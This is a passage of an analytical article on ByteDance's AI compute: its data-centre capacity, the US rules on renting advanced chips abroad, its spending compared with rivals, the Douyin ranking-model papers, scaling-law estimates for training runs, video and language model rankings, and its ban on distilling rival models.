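Chips also need buildings and electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance uses about 20% of China's data-centre capacity, which totals more than 24 gigawatts (ServerNews, *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР*, 2026). ByteDance's share is nearly 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Not all of it is for AI, since some serves videos and runs shops.

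Power in China does not seem to be the main constraint. The 250,000 H200s in the example would need about 0.4 gigawatts, including cooling, which is less than a tenth of the capacity ByteDance already uses. Developers are building another 20 gigawatts in China and have announced 30 more.

ByteDance leases most of its capacity in China. This lets it expand without paying for every building upfront, but it also means that its capital budget doesn't show everything it spends on compute. Buying a data centre counts as capital spending, while renting computing by the month usually counts as an operating cost, so two companies with the same compute could report very different capital spending.

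Renting abroad also gave Chinese companies access, over the internet, to the best Nvidia chips, which US rules kept out of China. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models this way in Southeast Asia, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. By the end of 2025, ByteDance was spending billions of dollars on overseas leases and planned to lease more in case it could not import the chips.

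Some landlords came to depend on this business. DayOne, a Singapore company with data centres in Johor, Malaysia, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer. Reuters presumed that the customer was ByteDance, 황 reports. ByteDance is also investing in its own overseas sites, including a $25 billion project in Thailand and an additional $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*.

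In November 2026, the US government moved to stop the renting of advanced chips. Officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that they wanted to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November.

The rule applies worldwide and requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the threshold with around 760 of them. The 250,000 chips in the example would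 total about 330 times the threshold.

ByteDance could not easily avoid the limit by splitting its work between small sites. Officials add together data centres that share resources over a network, and training one large model across several sites requires such a network. Using a middleman would not help, because the limit includes computing that a Chinese company obtains indirectly.

An exception lets online shops and social media companies still use the chips for commercial recommendation systems under certain conditions, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준*. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok's feed is an obvious candidate. Training a language model or generating videos would be much harder to describe as recommendation, so the rule may protect ByteDance's older use of compute while restricting the newer one.

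The effects will take some months to appear. Data centres that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The rule is interim, and the department is taking comments until 19 January.

The same rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, but it exempts many American companies. Chinese cloud and AI companies were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad just before the rule came out, according to a Reuters report that 황 cites. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of the year, and that the rule put projects there that depend on Chinese demand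 at risk.

### ByteDance and its rivals

ByteDance's budget is very large for a Chinese company. Tencent's accounts show capital spending of about 77 billion yuan in 2024, and Alibaba's show about 86 billion in the year to March 2025. Zheshang's forecast implies that ByteDance spent around 80 billion in 2024, roughly the same as the other two, before spending more than either in 2025. Alibaba has also pledged $53 billion for AI, according to Stocktwits' *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*, but planned to spend it over three years.

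The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, according to *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). ByteDance is not listed, so the total excludes it. If it did spend $70 billion, its budget would be about half that total. The May plan of 200 billion yuan would be about a fifth.

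American companies spend far more. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, more than four times the Financial Times figure for ByteDance. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to $725 billion in 2026, according to 鞭牛士Bianews, or an average of about $180 billion each. Even at the top of its range, ByteDance would spend less than 40% of that average. The difference in compute is probably even wider, because the American companies can buy Nvidia's newest chips without needing approval from two governments.

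Rhodium's Logan Wright thinks that for China as a whole, a shortage of money will probably be more decisive in the long run than the shortage of chips. He has a good case. Rhodium found that revenue from the listed companies' AI labs would cover less than 8% of their AI spending in 2026, and The New York Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all had negative cash flow.

At least for now, ByteDance has more money than it could easily spend on the chips it most wants. It earned $20 billion in half a year, and banks offered it $10 billion more than it first asked to borrow.

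## From compute to better recommendations: the precedent Liang cites

Liang's main evidence that ByteDance can trade computation for intelligence is the company's own history. Sun quotes him as saying that the approach "has always been consistent" since the company's first feeds, which required a lot of computation. Since 2025, ByteDance's engineers have published detailed papers on how Douyin ranks videos, including model sizes, computing requirements and results from live tests. Readers can use these papers to check how much computation the company used and what it gained.

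### How Douyin ranks a feed

Douyin has too many videos to run its best model on all of them, so it narrows the choice in stages. A fast search retrieves candidates, a lightweight model roughly filters them, and a large ranking model scores the videos that remain.

For each candidate video, the ranking model predicts how likely the user is to finish it, like it, share it, press "dislike" and so on. Software scores the video by multiplying each probability by the value Douyin puts on that action, according to BestHub's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a summary of the app's own explanation. The video with the highest score goes first. In a shop, the model can predict purchases in the same way.

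People at Douyin decide how many points each action is worth. Suppose they give 1 point for finishing a video, 5 for sharing it and minus 20 for disliking it. If the model predicts a 50% chance that a viewer will finish a cooking video, a 2% chance of a share and a 0.5% chance of a dislike, the video scores 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5. A prank video with chances of 60%, 1% and 2% scores 0.6 + 0.05 − 0.4 = 0.25, so the cooking video ranks higher. If Douyin ignored dislikes, the prank video would rank higher, by 0.65 to 0.6.

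The amount of computation depends on three numbers:

operations = refreshes × candidates per refresh × operations per candidate

A ranking model with 1.1 billion parameters needs about 2.2 billion operations per candidate. Scoring 1,000 candidates for one refresh takes 2.2 trillion operations, nearly a fifth of the 12 trillion that the hypothetical assistant needed to write a recipe. But people refresh a feed much more often than they ask for recipes. Feng reports in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* that Douyin has more than 600 million daily users. Doubling the number of users, candidates or parameters doubles the work, and the recommendations still have to arrive before the user notices a delay.

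### A model 70 times larger at the same speed

Given those costs, Douyin kept its ranking model small. The model it used before RankMixer had 15.8 million parameters (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, *RankMixer*, 2025). That count excludes the much larger tables that store a list of numbers for every user and video. Looking something up in those tables takes little arithmetic.

The old model also used 4.47% of its chips' arithmetic capacity. Engineers had built it from many small, hand-designed operations, a style that dates from when such models ran on CPUs. On an AI chip, each of these operations finishes almost at once, and the chip then waits for more data from memory.

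RankMixer replaces these operations with a few large ones:

1. Software turns more than 300 facts about the user, the video and the user's history into lists of numbers, and arranges them in 32 groups. (The engineers call the groups tokens, but they are not pieces of text.)
2. It cuts each group's list into 32 pieces and deals them out like cards, so that each new list has one piece from every group. This combines information about the user and the video without any multiplication.
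3. Each new list passes through its own small neural network. Separate networks keep common facts from drowning out rare ones, and the chip can run all 32 together.

The model repeats the last two steps once and then makes its predictions. A language model would combine the groups by attention, which measures how similar each item is to every other. That works for words, but the similarity between a user's identity and a video's length is hard to measure. When Zhu and colleagues tried attention in a smaller RankMixer, the model needed 72% more operations and was slightly less accurate.

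The full model has 1.1 billion parameters, 70 times as many as the old one, and uses 44.57% of the chips' capacity. A simple formula explains how it can be so much larger without being slower:

time = operations ÷ (maximum speed of the chip × share of that speed achieved)

The new model needs 2,106 billion operations for a batch of 512 examples, 19.7 times the old model's 107 billion. Engineers doubled the chips' maximum speed by storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, and raised the share of that speed the model used tenfold. The new model should therefore take 19.7 ÷ (2 × 10), or 0.99, times as long as the old one. That would cut the time from 14.5 milliseconds to 14.3, the figure Zhu and colleagues report. If the share had not risen, the new model would have taken about 143 milliseconds, and Douyin would have needed roughly ten times as many chips to serve the same users.

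ByteDance then tested RankMixer on live traffic for eight months, comparing users who had the new model with users who kept the old one. On Douyin, active days rose by 0.29% and time spent by 1.08%. With those increases, someone who opens the app 20 days a month would open it on one more day about every 17 months, and someone who uses it for 100 minutes a day would spend about 65 more seconds on it each day. The effect was largest among people who seldom used Douyin, whose active days rose by 1.74%.

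These changes are tiny for one person but valuable to a company of ByteDance's size. In advertising, RankMixer raised a measure of value to advertisers by 3.9%. At 2024 levels, a 1% increase in purchases through Douyin would add 35 billion yuan in sales.

RankMixer is an odd example of trading computation for intelligence, because ByteDance got more operations out of the chips it had and the cost of serving the model hardly changed. Its better predictions also came more from its design than from its number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a video the user finished above one the user did not. Enlarging a basic ranking model from 8.7 million to 95 million parameters raised its AUC by 0.15%, while using a RankMixer of about the same size instead raised it by 0.64%.

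### Remembering 100,000 videos

ByteDance's work on users' histories is a clearer example of trading computation for intelligence. A heavy Douyin user can watch about 100,000 videos a year, and older ones may reveal interests that the last few hundred do not, such as skiing, which returns every winter.

Attention takes a lot of computation here because it compares every video in the history with every other. A history of 500 videos has 250,000 such pairs, while one of 10,000 has 100 million. *LONGER* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the work by merging neighbouring videos and concentrating on the most recent ones. Using 40% of the history this way kept more than 95% of the improvement and cut the number of operations by about half. ByteDance has put the system into dozens of its services.

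In *Make It Long, Keep It Fast*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further with a model that compares the candidate with each past video but doesn't compare past videos with each other. A history 20 times as long therefore takes 20 times the work, instead of the 114 times they measured for a standard design.

On Douyin this raised time spent by 0.93%. It replaced an older system that first searched the history for relevant videos. The change increased spending on AI chips by 33% and cut spending on CPUs by 16%. The total cost rose by about 17%, which Guan and colleagues considered acceptable given the gains.

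The method requires too much computation at 100,000 videos, because the model repeats the comparison for every candidate. *SequenceO1* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compresses the history into a summary of about 1,000 entries. Because the summary does not depend on the candidate, Douyin can compute it once, store it for up to an hour and use it for every candidate. A stored summary is available for about 60% of requests. The model still processes the latest 10,000 videos individually.

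With this reuse, the long-history part of the model needs 64 times fewer operations than direct comparison would, and it keeps 83% of the improvement in accuracy. In a month-long test on Douyin, time spent rose by 1.5% and dislikes fell by 7%.

ByteDance has also combined the two lines of work. *MixFormer* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts histories and all other facts through one network, where the previous system used two. It was more accurate with about half the operations, but the gains in live use were small.

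| Change to Douyin's ranking | Source | Time spent | Active days or 30-day activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model enlarged from 16 million to 1.1 billion parameters | Zhu and colleagues | +1.08% | +0.29% |
| Histories of 10,000 videos | Guan and colleagues, 2025 | +0.93% | +0.12% |
| One network for histories and other facts | Huang and colleagues | +0.28% | +0.04% |
| Histories of 100,000 videos | Guan and colleagues, 2026 | +1.50% | +0.20% |

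If all these gains lasted and none overlapped, they would have raised time spent by a combined 3.8% or so. That is a good result for the engineering effort, but ByteDance's revenue grew by 29% in 2025 alone, so ranking improvements like these probably explain only a small part of its growth.

### A rate of exchange, and a falling one

For recommendations, ByteDance's engineers have published the rate of exchange that Liang's formula lacks. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMixer-Large*, redesigned RankMixer, which was hard to train with more than a few layers and had stopped at about 1 billion parameters. They measured how far models of different sizes improved predictions of purchases in Douyin's e-commerce business, compared with a basic model:

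| Parameters | Trillion operations per batch | Improvement in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 4.2 | 0.94% |
| 4.6 billion | 29.8 | 1.14% |
| 7.6 billion | 49.0 | 1.20% |

Using nearly 12 times as much computation raised the improvement from 0.94% to 1.20%, so the returns diminish quickly. Larger models also need more data. In live streaming, a model with 2.3 billion parameters beat its smaller predecessor by 0.41% after training on 30 days of records and by 0.70% after training on 60 days.

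The extra accuracy still raised e-commerce orders by 1.66% and payments in live streaming by 1.4% in live tests against RankMixer. ByteDance runs a version with 7 billion parameters in advertising, where the main part of the model uses 60% of the chips' capacity, and one with 4 billion in e-commerce. On TikTok, a different model that enlarges both the history and the rest of the network raised the value of goods sold through videos by about 6% per user, according to *HELIX* (2026).

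ByteDance's employees wrote all these papers, and a company has little reason to publish a test that failed. Work from its rivals gives some independent support. Kuaishou, Douyin's main Chinese competitor, tested its own enlarged ranking model for a week, and watch time on its main app rose by 0.73% (*UniFormer*, 2026). This makes the general finding more credible, but also means that ByteDance cannot expect larger ranking models to keep it ahead for long. *Expand More, Shrink Less* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Tencent, reports that RankMixer leaves much of its added capacity unused, because the lists of numbers it learns vary in fewer ways than their length allows.

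Liang's claim of continuity is therefore only partly right. Ranking each refresh separately may well have taken a lot of computation in 2012, and ByteDance has since used more to process longer histories. But the ranking model that RankMixer replaced was tiny and used less than 5% of its chips' arithmetic capacity. Zhu and colleagues also cite the progress of large language models as a reason for trying bigger ranking models. So the idea of greatly enlarging a model to get better results seems to have passed from language models to ByteDance's feeds, the reverse of the order in Liang's account.

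### Is more time a better experience?

Liang's formula is about better experience, while the live tests measure what people do. There is a good case for treating behaviour as evidence of experience. Someone who swipes away after two seconds has given an honest opinion without effort, and Douyin collects far more of these than it could survey answers. The tests also measured more than time spent. With SequenceO1, people finished, liked and commented on more videos and disliked fewer, and a worse feed would be unlikely to produce all of those changes. Users of the 10,000-video system saw 1.6% more categories of content on average, which is mild evidence against the worry that better predictions trap people in a narrow range of videos.

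But time spent also rises when people find it hard to stop. A test that counts minutes scores an extra half-hour the same whether the user enjoyed it or had meant to go to sleep. It can also count an improvement as a failure, because someone who wants to fix a dripping tap may close the app sooner if the first video explains how than if she needs five.

Predictions of behaviour can also favour the wrong videos. In an explanation summarised by BestHub, Douyin concedes that good medium-length videos can lose out because fewer people finish them, and that optimising without constraints can spread inappropriate content. Feng quotes the company as saying that its algorithms find "correlations between user behaviour and content features, rather than understanding the content itself". If a distressed teenager watches videos about self-harm to the end, a model that has learned only from behaviour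 will predict that she will finish the next one too. An employee worried about such content leaked an internal description of TikTok's ranking formula to The New York Times, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*.

Active days are a somewhat better measure than minutes, because returning the next day is more of a choice than watching one more video, though habit can bring people back too. In every test in the first table, active days rose much less than time spent. The reported results don't include what users thought of the change. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) registers a trial that comes closer to that question. It studies whether people who learn more about personalised recommendations choose to turn them off. If many did, their watching would be weak evidence that they valued the feed.

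The problem is harder for an assistant such as Doubao. A ranking model has to predict a few actions, and each swipe shows within seconds whether a prediction was right. An assistant may have to write a contract or explain a medical result, and the user may not discover a mistake for months. Some of what ByteDance learned from its feeds should carry over, especially how to keep chips busy and avoid repeating work. But minutes of use are an even worse measure of quality for an assistant than for a feed, because a user who gets the right answer at once spends less time than one who has to ask five times.

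## From compute to language and video models

ByteDance also applies Liang's formula to its language and video models. Zhu Wenjia is a manager at Seed responsible for post-training, the work engineers do on a model after it has learned from its main body of data. On 3 December 2026 he gave the division's first detailed public account of its methods. According to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), he called trading computation for intelligence the underlying logic of large models. He also said Seed believed in the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

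### What more computation buys

A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. The researchers estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in these estimates but kept the form of the equation.

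Training takes about 6ND operations. Each prediction takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which the researchers built to test their formula, had only 70 billion parameters but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Both took roughly the same amount of computation to train. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, and Chinchilla did better in tests too. So even in 2022, the results a company got from a given amount of computation depended on how it used that computation.

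Because the exponents a and b are small, further improvement is expensive. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.82. Doubling both numbers takes four times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.80. That raises the probability the model typically gives the correct token from 16.1% to 16.6%. (These models are far larger than the ones DeepMind tested, so the figures are only illustrative.)

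A gain of half a percentage point may matter more than its size suggests, because most tokens in a text are easy to predict and a larger model may improve most on the difficult ones, such as the key step in a proof. Zhu made a similar case for larger models, saying that small ones might do well on everyday tasks but had a low ceiling on rare ones, according to 财联社, which published most of his speech.

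The formula covers only pre-training, and companies have since found other uses for compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, software checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Companies can also let the finished model reason for longer. Writing 30,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer takes about 100 times as much computation as writing a 300-token recipe. Zhu said the leading American labs had already bet on longer reasoning in the second half of 2024.

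### An 87-day training run

Suppose ByteDance trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Many large models contain a great number of sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones a token actually uses, and they determine the amount of computation:

6 × 100 billion × 50 trillion = 3 × 10^25 operations

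An H200 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. With 10,000 of them, the run takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. The chips cost $400 million, at an all-in price of $40,000 each. The run uses about 5% of their five-year life, so its share of that cost is around $19 million, plus electricity. ByteDance reportedly spent about $21 billion on capital projects in 2025, so it could easily afford the run.

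Other uses take much more compute. Zhu cited industry estimates that the leading American labs pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. At least half of those tokens may be synthetic data, which AI models generate for training. He said getting 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens might require generating 1,000 trillion, because most would not be good enough.

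| Task | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the example model | 100 billion | 50 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | 87 days |
| Generate synthetic data | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 2 × 10^26 | 579 days |
| Answer one day's requests at the June 2026 rate | 20 billion | 180 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 21 days |

By this estimate, ByteDance would need about 208,000 chips to answer its users' requests as they arrive, against 10,000 for the training run. The estimate is rough because ByteDance does not publish the size of the models that handle most of its traffic and because, according to people close to Volcano Engine, more than half of the tokens come from its image and video models. Reusing earlier results can reduce the number of chips needed, while waiting for data from memory increases it. But the estimate would have to be very far off for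 training to need more chips than answering requests.

Experiments can also use more computation than the final training run. Researchers first test ideas on smaller models, and 1,000 tests that each use 1% of the final run's computation together use ten times as much as the run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of released models.

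For a model of this size, experiments and inference are a tighter limit than a single training run. Inference also affects how companies train, since training a smaller model for longer can save money overall by making each answer cheaper. The example model is trained on 500 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A single run can still be the bottleneck for a much larger model, because training needs thousands of good chips on one fast network, and ByteDance cannot freely buy those chips.

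### Better methods need less compute

The compute needed to reach a given level of intelligence also falls quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a rival whose methods are one year ahead needs a sixth of the compute to build an equally good model, and a rival two years ahead needs a thirty-sixth. With a one-year lead, a rival could match the example model using 5 × 10^24 operations, which would take 10,000 chips about two weeks instead of 87 days.

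Even if ByteDance spent $70 billion in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would spend about 2.6 times as much on average. A lead of just over six months in methods would make up for that difference. But if ByteDance were a year behind in methods, the two disadvantages would multiply, and its spending would be equivalent to only about a fifteenth of their average.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. ByteDance could do 10^26 operations in 58 days with 50,000 H200s, so having too little compute for a large enough final run is probably not the main reason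 its language models lag.

But better methods also depend on compute, because researchers discover them by running experiments. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can also trade computation for intelligence by running experiments, although the return depends heavily on which ones its researchers choose.

ByteDance has also developed its own methods. Zhu said that MegaScale, a training system it built in 2023, used more than 55% of its chips' maximum speed, at least 1.3 times as much as the main open-source systems of the time. At 55% instead of 40%, the example run would take 63 days. In late 2024 Seed proposed Hyper-Connections, which widen the path that carries information from one layer of a model to the next. Zhu said a mixture-of-experts model learned 1.8 times as fast with them. That speedup equals about four months of progress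 at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

DeepSeek developed the idea further and used it in its V4 model, so ByteDance's research also helped a competitor. Something similar may have happened with Ouro, a family of small models that Seed released in October 2025. Ouro passes data through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar design. Publishing such work helps ByteDance recruit researchers and build a reputation, but it also lets rivals use the methods.

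### Seedance was first in May and sixth in December

ByteDance's best evidence for its approach comes from video. In 2025 most developers thought they had little left to gain from larger pre-training runs for video models, and they turned to post-training. Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video models, tried training a larger one but gave up partway. 陈 and 高 (2026) report in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* that ByteDance put more money and compute into pre-training. After almost a year of work, ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. 陈 and 高 describe the 200-billion-parameter model as the first video generator built entirely on the mixture-of-experts design.

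Two websites rank video models by blind votes. People compare two clips made from the same prompt or picture, and each site converts their choices into ratings. A lead of 100 points means people would prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

In May 2026 ByteDance's model led Alibaba's by 22 points at the top of Arena (2026). *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* identifies the models as Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0. The two were level in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, more than 100 points ahead of the next model, but HappyHorse was well ahead for clips without sound. Seedance 2.0 later ranked narrowly ahead of models from Google and the Chinese start-up MiniMax in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

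ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. By 1 December, Arena listed it sixth, behind three Google models and Kling 4.0 and tied with a model from xAI. It came third in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, but the top seven were too close to rank reliably.

| Ranking | Date | ByteDance's model | Position and rating | Leader or nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text to video | 12 May 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | 1st, 1,457 | HappyHorse-1.0, 1,435 |
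| Artificial Analysis, text to video with sound | Newest model from May 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | Joint 1st, 1,211 | HappyHorse-1.0, 1,211 |
| Artificial Analysis, image to video with sound | Newest model from August 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | 1st, 1,191 | MiniMax H3, 1,184 |
| Artificial Analysis, image to video with sound (v1.1) | Newest model from October 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | 3rd, 1,138 | MiniMax H3, 1,140 |
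| Arena, text to video | 1 December 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | 6th, 1,487 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1,541 |

Seedance is still close to the best. On the December figures, people would prefer Google's leading model to Seedance 2.5 about 58% of the time. But Seedance 2.5 was only seven points above Seedance 2.0, so voters had almost no preference between them. ByteDance charged $34.12 per minute of high-definition video, according to Artificial Analysis, about seven times the price of the MiniMax model with almost the same rating.

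Votes on single clips may miss some of what Seedance 2.5 adds. It can make clips of up to 30 seconds, use reference images and sound to keep characters consistent, and change one part of a video without regenerating the rest, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026). A film-maker would value these features even if a single clip looked no better. The late-December date for Seedance 3.0 comes from a film-maker's social media post, and ByteDance has not confirmed it.

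### The language models fall behind

Seed 2.0, the language model released at about the same time as Seedance 2.0, had a much quieter reception. 陈 and 高 report that it handled the rush of consumers over Chinese New Year well and pleased ByteDance's staff. But programmers and companies were choosing models for their ability to write code, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were clearly better at that. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which several outside evaluations placed close to the best closed foreign models.

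In August, 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) put ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro 21st in a global ranking of language models, with Kimi K3 second and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth. The article does not name the ranking, so readers cannot check what it measured, but the order fits other accounts. In December, 钛媒体 wrote that the industry generally considered ByteDance behind Moonshot and Zhipu in coding and agents. ByteDance probably trails DeepSeek too, since The Information named DeepSeek among the rivals ByteDance wants to catch, but the size of that gap is unknown.

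The American leaders are further ahead. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. If Seed still trails Kimi, it is more than three months behind those closed models.

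Liang had admitted at the staff meeting on 6 August that this gap was widening, but said Seedance was at the technological frontier, Caixin reported. The claim about Seedance was fair at the time. He also admitted that Doubao's models did not stand out in coding and used Anthropic's Claude Code as an example, according to 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026).

Liang told staff to accept being behind for a while and not to let the pressure distort their work. Tan Dai, the head of Volcano Engine, said the company should focus on the basics and aim for the first tier over the long term, without tricks, 钛媒体 reported. Both were comparing ByteDance with foreign companies. The comparison with Moonshot is more awkward because Moonshot has less compute than ByteDance, whereas American labs have more.

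In December, Zhu said more specifically that the leading American labs had a head start on ByteDance in research and engineering, more valuable data coming back from their users, and more skill in making synthetic data. Progress in coding had also been faster than Seed expected. He added that the loss of Seed's internal models had fallen fairly quickly during 2026. If so, Seed's pre-training is improving, but that does not guarantee a better coding assistant, and outsiders cannot test these models because ByteDance has not released them.

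### A model above 5 trillion parameters

ByteDance hopes to catch up partly by building a much larger model. On 6 August 陈 and 高 reported that it was discussing one with more than 5 trillion parameters. The largest Chinese models then known were Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, and Qwen 3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion. Someone close to Seed said the attempt was "like a gamble". The plan was at an early stage, and ByteDance might never release the model.

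A day later the Financial Times reported a size of up to 10 trillion parameters. According to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), which relayed the story, ByteDance had already begun pre-training, which usually takes three to six months, and would settle the exact size later. If the run began around the start of August and went well, it would finish between November 2026 and February 2027. In his December speech Zhu said only that Seed wanted its next base model to be larger.

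The computation needed to train a model depends on how many parameters it uses for each token, which can be a small fraction of the total. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about 5.5%. If a 10-trillion-parameter model used 5%, it would have 500 billion active parameters. Training it on 50 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations, or 87 days on 50,000 H200s. Training it on 200 trillion tokens, the amount Zhu attributed to the American labs, would take four times as much computation, or nearly six months on 100,000 H200s. A single run of this size could strain ByteDance's supply of chips.

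ByteDance would also need much more data. 钛媒体 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's public stock of high-quality human text is about 300 trillion tokens. Zhu agreed that a larger model makes sense only with a large increase in good data, and said that Seed had worked hard to collect and buy it. ByteDance has declined to invest in other companies that build general models, to concentrate its resources on this kind of scaling.

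The industry estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion parameters and its Fable 5 about 5 trillion, which would put them in the same range as the 10 trillion ByteDance plans. Anthropic has published neither figure. Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models, and they could be wrong about size too. ByteDance would be taking a considerable risk if it chose its model's size mainly to match these estimates.

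The plan has a precedent in Seedance, ByteDance's video model, which the company scaled up after others had stopped, briefly leading the world. But nearly every leading developer of language models is already building larger ones, so ByteDance cannot expect to surprise its competitors in the same way. It will have to use the extra parameters at least as well as they use theirs.

### Why ByteDance won't train on its rivals' answers

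ByteDance could improve its language models faster by distillation. It would record a stronger model's answers to millions of questions, along with any visible reasoning, and train its own model to produce similar text. This takes much less computation than discovering the same ways of reasoning through trial and error.

ByteDance's ban on distilling rival AI models dates from 2023, according to a report by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, summarised in Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*. That April, ByteDance introduced checks on how staff used OpenAI's models, and its model team then banned their output from training data. The company later compared samples of its own models' answers with GPT's, partly to catch annotators who had secretly used GPT to do their work.

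Seed's researchers reopened the question of distillation at least three times. Some argued for it after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. More supported it around the end of that year, when American labs were installing Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy. The third and fiercest debate followed Kimi K3. Researchers proposed that ByteDance learn only from open-weight models, which it could download and run on its own servers, but Zhang Yiming rejected that compromise too.

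Researchers may still train one ByteDance model on the output of another. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) also notes that the original report of Zhang's July remarks did not describe a companywide ban on all distillation. Luo reports that Seed has since written a more explicit policy that covers open-weight models such as K3 and begun using technical checks to trace violations.

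Zhang's main argument to Seed was that distillation would reproduce abilities Anthropic's Claude already had, so ByteDance could keep getting closer but would struggle to move ahead, according to 陈 and 高. He also told staff not to use other companies' output "to achieve short-term leaderboard rankings", in the words of Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

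Zhu also gave two technical reasons. He expects distillation to become less useful, because future models will do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read. More importantly, he said, distillation keeps a company from seeing whether its own work is any good. Suppose better pre-training data raises a model's test score from 60 to 63. If engineers then add several trillion tokens of distilled data, the old and new versions might both score 75. The researchers could no longer tell which data was better and would learn little about how to make the next improvement themselves.

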